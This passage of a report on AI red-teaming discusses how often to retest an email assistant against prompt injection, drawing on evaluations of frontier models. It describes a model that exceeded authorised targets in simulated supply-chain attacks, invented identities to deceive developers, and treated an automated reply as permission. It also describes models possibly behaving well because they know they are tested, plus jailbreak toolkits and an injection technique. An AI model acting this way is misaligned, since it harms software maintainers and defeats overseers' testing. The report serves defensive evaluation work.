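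Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that 29.2% of GPT-6 Astra's runs ended in a successful supply-chain attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol carried one out in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. This kind of attack slips malicious code into software that others rely on. GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It often asked permission before attacking, received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated the reply as approval. When AISI rewrote the instructions to make the permitted targets explicit, the model completed attacks only occasionally.

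AISI had switched off the filters that are meant to block such attacks in the released product, and the test involved no real system. AISI said the main limitation was that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. The result is therefore good evidence of what the model is inclined to do, but much weaker evidence of what customers would see.

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and AISI published its own report on 28 September. AISI's findings were already public by then, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on the first day, has sections on AISI's evaluations. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the new model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" but left out AISI's findings, as Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points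 out. Socket sells protection against supply-chain attacks, so it has a reason to stress these findings, but a customer who read only the announcement would have missed them.

OpenAI's own test, which Socket quotes, gave the opposite result. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Both results could be right, since the tests used different tasks and safeguards. But under a release criterion of "stays within scope at least as well as the previous model", GPT-6 Astra would have passed on OpenAI's test and failed on AISI's. A criterion therefore has to specify the test as well as the threshold, and preferably whose test counts when the results conflict.

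AISI's finding did not block the release, and AISI had no power to block it. OpenAI limited the model's hacking functions, but it had announced that step before launch because the model was so capable. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether AISI's test changed anything.

The timing was similar with GPT-6.2 Astra. On 1 December AISI reported that the model had taken over a well-defended simulated company network in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. This capability evaluation was again run without the product's safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other caveats, including that no human defenders were watching and that a faulty router setting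 made the start easier than AISI intended.

By then the model had been on sale for two weeks. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's reply that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that customers get one with stricter safeguards. Either OpenAI knew the result before the launch and judged those safeguards sufficient, or the test came too late to affect the launch.

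### Is the testing for show?

Critics who call red-teaming "security theater" can find support in both cases. The only test that stopped a release was the company's own, and the company has not published the standard it used. The independent test produced the more alarming result, but the model still went on sale. Janssen warns that without structural independence, red-teaming can become "a performative confirmation exercise". A developer that chooses the tests, the pass mark and the wording of the announcement can easily turn it into one.

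The charge that OpenAI tested only for show still goes too far. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when hardly anyone outside the company knew of its faults, and it included AISI's results in the system card. A company that tested only for show would have released the model and might have left out the results. Heavy scrutiny after the summer's break-ins and the prospect of good publicity may well have influenced OpenAI, but it still needed a test to know which model to hold back.

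Tests that cannot block a release can also do some good. Because AISI published its figures, a company choosing a model for a coding agent knows to run it in isolation and to check what it sends out. On the day of AISI's second report, the British National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. But these benefits go to people defending themselves against a model that is already out.

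A more troubling version of the charge concerns the model's behaviour rather than the company's. Transformer, a news site that covers AI, observed that GPT-6 Astra is remarkably aware of being evaluated and might be behaving well in order to pass. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness. If so, even a sincere company with a strict pass mark, fixed in advance, could approve a model that behaved well only because it was being tested. OpenAI conceded part of this on 9 September, six days after the launch, when it added to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

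The email company can't determine what its supplier's model has learned about tests, but it can make sure its own test affects the release decision. If the managing director sees that the 4.9% result exceeds the 2% ceiling and still approves the unrestricted assistant, the test was for show, however carefully the team ran it. Shipping the read-only version that can write only to colleagues would mean the test had changed what customers get.

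## How often should tests be repeated as attacks change?

Suppose the email company releases the restricted assistant in December 2026. This version can read the customer database but not change it, and it can send messages only to colleagues. The company keeps the unrestricted build for further testing.

In February a researcher publishes a new trick in which the malicious email imitates an earlier exchange where the user asked for the file. The team rewrites the 60 December scenarios to use this trick and runs them in March on the same build, with the same version of the supplier's model. The attack succeeds in 12 of the 60.

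The December record is still accurate, since those 300 attempts did fail, but it is now a poor guide to what a stranger can do by email.

### Why a result ages

Attackers improve even when the product doesn't change. They publish methods that nobody had tried at the time of the test, and they build stronger automated tools. Claude Opus 4.5 had resisted every attempt, but a few months later a stronger automated attacker succeeded against it.

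Attacks also take less effort once somebody has packaged them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit built by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, that can combine 67 known jailbreak techniques, such as role-play, fake documents and encodings, in more than 100 million valid ways. In July 2026, the team tried 1,000 random combinations on each of four leading models, looking for universal jailbreaks, which they defined as those that succeed on more than 75% of forbidden requests in at least one of five dangerous subjects.

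They found 63 universal combinations for xAI's Grok 4.5, at an estimated $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated $278 each. When experts chose the combinations, 385 of 500 were universal for Grok and 231 for Gemini. A test that assumed an attacker needs weeks and a large budget would be out of date for models like these.

The behavior of the people around a system can also change. A user who has approved a hundred harmless messages will probably read the next warning less carefully, so the company's approval rule may protect less in March than it did in December.

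### How long does it take to break a model?

The best evidence on how much effort attacks take concerns jailbreaks rather than prompt injection. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert used a publicly known weakness to find a universal jailbreak for the older system in 10 minutes. Finding one for the newer system took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

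OpenAI has since published two results from the same institute. The April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 reports a universal jailbreak for malicious hacking requests that took six hours of expert work. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours.

| System | Forbidden subject | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
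|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed, six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Hacking | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Hacking | Often within hours |

These figures don't form a trend, because they depend heavily on the subject tested and also on the testers' access. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, the speaker says their team needed about five hours to break one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. With GPT-5.6, the institute had access that real attackers lack. It could read the exact policy wording and the reasoning of the model that screens conversations, and it could see immediately how the filters had classified each attempt.

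The figures do show that some developers have made their models much harder to break, but that skilled people still break them in less than a working day. The UK AI Security Institute attributes the improvement mostly to developers' work on safeguards, and found almost no correlation between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack. The email company therefore can't keep relying on an old test just because its supplier provides a more capable model.

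These figures don't measure how quickly a test result becomes outdated, because each describes a different system around the time of its release. To measure that, testers would have to attack one unchanged version every few months with the best methods available at the time. The retest of Opus 4.5 comes close, but one case isn't enough to justify any particular interval between tests.

### What should prompt a repeat?

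A company has three good reasons to test an unchanged or barely changed product again, and each calls for different work.

| Reason | What the team runs | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| A new build | The regression suite, automatically | Old holes that have reopened |
| A new attack or an incident | The new technique, adapted to every path in the drawing | Whether this technique works here |
| A date in the calendar | Fresh adaptive attacks, preferably by new people | Attacks that nobody has reported |

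The email company's March test was the middle kind. It depended on somebody noticing the researcher's article, so the company needs a named person to watch for new techniques and an address where outsiders can report them. Small firms can easily forget this job because it produces nothing most weeks.

Tests should be repeated on set dates as well as when new attacks are reported, mainly because criminals keep some attacks secret. A set date also protects against optimism, because a team without one can always decide that nothing important has happened lately.

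As described earlier, a product change may call for a new full test before the next scheduled one is due. That test can also restart the schedule, provided it tried new attacks on the changed system and not only old ones.

### Old holes and new ones

The regression suite contains only attacks that the company has already found and blocked, so the system should score perfectly on it. A perfect score means that those attacks still fail, but it is little evidence that the system would stop new ones, because the suite leaves out attacks the company hasn't found.

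OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The best one got past all the safeguards and succeeded on 10% of the tasks in a hacking test, but on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The British testers still found new universal jailbreaks in every round. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the ones they reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

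Testing with a broad set of known techniques has the same limit. Days after GPT-5.6 launched, Timm and colleagues tried their 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones on Sol, the largest model in the family, and found no universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the estimated cost of finding one above $14,000. Like the email company's upper limit on its success rate, that lower bound is calculated from a run that found nothing. It holds only for someone who searches as FAR.AI did, with a toolkit that excluded attacks that adjust to the model's replies. The British testers had better access and attacked earlier versions, so the two results don't contradict each other, but anyone who saw only FAR.AI's result would have been far too confident.

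Known attacks are still worth running. Two of the four models failed FAR.AI's test badly, and defences that other developers already use would have prevented many of the failures.

Timm and colleagues adapted published jailbreaks instead of copying them, because developers tend to block the exact prompts that circulate widely while the underlying trick still works. The email company's regression suite could likewise pass because the supplier's model had memorized the 50 old emails. The team should keep the original texts for comparison and generate some reworded versions for each run.

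One attempt per scenario is also too few. Suppose a later change reopened the five scenarios that still leaked after the first fix, and each leaked in about one attempt in five. One attempt per scenario would miss all five about 33% of the time. With three attempts per scenario, the chance of missing all five would fall to 3.5%.

Many build systems automatically repeat a failed test and accept a pass on the second try, which is sensible when a slow network caused the failure. But an attack that works one time in five will usually fail on the second try, so the build system would pass the test despite the first successful attack. Any successful attack in the regression suite should stop the build until somebody has read the transcript.

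### Comparing one run with another

A company that repeats its tests can't tell whether the product is getting safer by comparing the percentages from each round, because the attacks, the scorer and the attackers' skill may all have changed.

Testers can keep part of the test fixed and replace the rest. The email company could reuse the same 30 scenarios in every quarterly test and write 30 new ones each time. The fixed scenarios show changes in the product, and the new ones cover recent attacks. The fixed set should include some attacks that still succeed occasionally, because if every attack in it always fails, it can only show that the product has got worse.

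When the team improves the scorer, they should also run the new version on the old transcripts. Otherwise the assistant will look less secure just because the new scorer detects more leaks. Comparisons between test rounds should also account for the attackers' budget, since 12 successes after 40 hours of work suggest a much less secure assistant than 12 after 400.

In its card, OpenAI warns against comparing the new scores with most earlier ones because its graders, policies and data change over time. It runs older models through the current test instead. That is good practice, but the versions it tests are recent and may differ from those it launched. OpenAI also predicts from past conversations how often a new model will break its content rules. It had changed the method so much since GPT-5.5 that it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 predictions against what happened. To find out whether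 its forecasts are accurate, a developer has to keep the old method running until the results come in.

Teams should also run new attacks on the old version. Suppose the email company releases build 2.5 to its testers in April. The build includes a fix that labels every message with its verified sender, which is meant to stop a stranger from faking an earlier exchange. The team runs the old and new attacks on both builds, with five attempts at each scenario.

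| Scenarios with at least one success | December's attacks | March's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Build 2.4.1 | 0 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Build 2.5 | 0 of 60 | 2 of 60 |

The fix clearly helped against the new attack. But a manager who compared the old build's result in December with the new build's result in April would see a rise from zero to two, and might conclude that the fix had made the assistant worse. If the manager saw only the results of December's attacks, the two builds would seem equally good.

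This comparison requires the old build and the old model. If the supplier is about to retire the old model, the team should run its newest attacks on it first.

A single total across subjects can hide increases in some and decreases in others. Timm and colleagues ran the same expert-guided attacks on Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. The number of universal jailbreaks for biological misuse fell from ten to zero, while the number in each of the other four subjects stayed about the same or rose. These results would give a customer worried about biological weapons a reason to prefer the newer model, but not a customer worried about hacking.

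### What the company does in March

Before changing anything, the team has to rule out that the system has weakened. It checks the build number and the model version, then repeats December's 60 scenarios, which again produce no successes. The assistant is as resistant as before to the old attacks, and the new one is stronger. Chance can't explain the difference either, because the team would have expected only about three successes if the new technique had worked in 4.9% of scenarios.

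The 4.9% limit still holds for attacks like December's. The measured rate for the new technique is 20% of scenarios, but with only 60 scenarios, the true rate could be between about 11% and 32%.

The company leaves the old record as it is and adds a dated note, where it refers readers to the March run and says the December result should no longer be used as evidence about this kind of attack. Editing the record would destroy the evidence of what the company knew when it approved the release, and the record would no longer match the hash the company gave to an outsider.

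The firm now has to decide whether the approval still holds. The managing director approved the restricted assistant because its software blocks messages to strangers and changes to records, even when the model follows an attacker's instructions. The team therefore runs the 12 successful attacks on the restricted version. If no data leaves the firm and no record changes, the approval can stand, but the firm has to revise the statement of residual risk to say that a published technique makes the assistant follow strangers' instructions in about one scenario in five, and that the firm relies on the restrictions to keep its data in.

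Customers can keep using the product in the meantime. The company searches its logs for signs of the technique, tells customers what it has found and warns the model's supplier. It adds the 12 successful attacks to its regression suite, which grows from 50 scenarios to 62. It also has to postpone its plan to lift the restrictions, because even build 2.5 fails in two scenarios and the company had required 149 without a successful attack.

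If the company had released the unrestricted assistant, it would have had to treat the approval as suspended, because a 20% rate is ten times its own ceiling and the attack leaks whole files. It should then have switched on the two restrictions the same day, without waiting for a proper fix, and found out which customers had already lost data.

### Claude Fable 5: a finding three days after launch

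A case from June 2026 shows how disruptive a finding after release can be. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for selected partners. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

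Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains what led to the government's order in more detail than the report cited earlier on the Commerce Department's letter. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 so that it identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report and issued the order. This is the company's own account. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's first statement, which said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

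Anthropic argues that the finding was minor. In its tests, less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Three days is hardly enough time for attack methods to advance, so the earlier test looks incomplete rather than outdated. The developer has to do much the same thing either way: reproduce the attack, judge its severity, fix it and test again. The fix, a new filter, also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so a retest should measure how often the repaired product interferes with legitimate work as well as whether the attack still succeeds.

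The government and the company had no agreed scale for judging the finding. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates a jailbreak on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

Most of these criteria also apply to the email assistant. The March technique scores high on three of the four because it works on several paths, takes little effort and is already public. The remaining criterion doesn't suit prompt injection, because an attacker who wants salary files needs no technical help from the model. The value of what the attacker can reach is a better measure.

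### How often do official texts require a test?

Under the EU Code, developers can set time-based trigger points for their lighter evaluations. They review their whole Safety and Security Framework at least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, or earlier if something has undermined the framework.

The most demanding schedule applies to a developer's most capable models. Samwald and colleagues require an updated Model Report at least every six months, based on a full risk assessment. The developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and available tools haven't changed since the last report, if a more capable model will follow within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer than a reference model for every systemic risk.

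The exception for unchanged models is the weak point, because these are the models whose test results go out of date unnoticed. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring developers to keep watching after release for grounds that would require an earlier update. But a developer that doesn't look hard may never find any, and if its model is unchanged, no six-month deadline forces it to look.

Outsiders can help fill that gap. The Code requires developers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. A developer normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

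Older security rules use longer intervals.

| Text | What must be repeated | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Model Report update with a full assessment | 6 months, with exceptions |
| EU Code | Review of the Framework | 12 months |
| PCI DSS | Penetration test | 12 months |
| DORA | Penetration test modelled on real attackers | 3 years, unless the supervisor changes it |

PCI DSS, the payment-card standard, and DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act for financial firms, both pair a frequent, shallow check with a rarer, deeper one. That structure suits AI products well, even if the intervals don't. PCI DSS combines a yearly penetration test with cheaper vulnerability scans every three months. DORA requires simple yearly tests of systems that support critical functions, and a deeper test every three years for firms that supervisors select. The deeper test is slow, expensive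 and somewhat risky because it takes place on live systems.

China reportedly has companies refresh their banks of test questions every month, though this needs checking against the text of the standard. New questions help only if they reflect new attacks, so a company could replace 200 questions a month with similar ones and learn nothing.

None of these intervals appears to be based on a measurement of how fast attacks change. Six and 12 months match company reporting cycles, and three years probably reflects how much testing a bank can manage. The intervals are defensible as upper limits, since some deadline is better than none. But a developer that tests every six months to follow the Code has no evidence that its results stay valid that long.

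### Should evidence expire?

An approval with an expiry date would end unless somebody renewed it. At present, an approval normally lasts until somebody objects, and it may be nobody's job to object.

One objection to expiry dates for test results is that any date is arbitrary. A result can become useless the day after a test, and a date six months away may encourage people to trust it until then. A result can also stay sound for years if the protection is a simple block in ordinary software. Another risk is that a manager renews the result by signing the same page twice a year without retesting.

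These objections are much stronger against an expiry date on the record than against one on the approval. The record describes what happened on 1 December, and that never stops being true. The approval is a judgement that the product is safe enough to sell now, so it makes sense for it to lapse. The company can set the approval to end after six months, or earlier if a condition it listed in advance is met, such as a public attack that exceeds the 2% ceiling. Renewal should require at least one new run with attacks written since the last run.

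When the date passes, it is better for the product to fall back to its restricted version, which customers can tolerate for a few weeks, than to be switched off. Switching off a product that thousands of people rely on would do real harm, and managers would quickly learn to extend the date. A developer that has published its model's weights can't impose a restricted version, so an expiry date on its approval would be little more than a reminder to warn users.

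### What repeated testing costs

Each full test takes the email company about 55 hours, 40 for the two testers and 15 for reading the transcripts. Testing more often reduces the time that an attack nobody has reported stays undiscovered.

If such attacks appear at random moments and every test is certain to find them, the average delay is half the interval between tests. Real tests miss things. If each test has an independent chance d of finding the attack and the interval is L, the average delay is

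L × (1/d − 1/2).

| Interval | Work per year | Average delay if every test finds the attack | Average delay if half do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 55 hours | 6 months | 18 months |
| Quarterly | 220 hours | 6 weeks | 4.5 months |
| Monthly | 660 hours | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |

Improving each test can shorten the delay in finding new attacks more than testing more often. If quarterly tests each find half of new attacks, doubling their frequency halves the delay to a little over two months. Keeping them quarterly but making each one certain to find the attack cuts the delay to six weeks. No test is certain, but the comparison is a reason to spend money on skilled attackers before more frequent tests. The formula also overstates the benefit of repeating tests with the same team, since two testers who miss a trick in March will probably miss it again in June. Changing one of the testers each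 time would help.

Frequent testing also tires the people who do it, which is harder to quantify. A team that writes new attacks every month will start to recycle old ones, and whoever reads the transcripts will start to skim after several clean runs. Engineers would also pay less attention to the regression suite if it constantly raised alarms. Automation can do some of the work. OpenAI, for example, promised to run its automated red-teaming continuously while GPT-5.6 was in use. A small firm can't match that amount of computing, but it can run a modest attack program overnight and have a person review only the successes and near misses.

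For the email assistant, quarterly tests seem about right. They take roughly five and a half weeks of one person's time a year, which is reasonable for a product that can open salary files and customer records. The company also runs the regression suite on every build and briefly tries each newly published technique within a few days. If the assistant could only draft replies for the user to send, a yearly test might be enough. If the company lifts the restrictions, it should test more often for the first few months, because the assistant's safety will then depend more on how the model responds to future emails.
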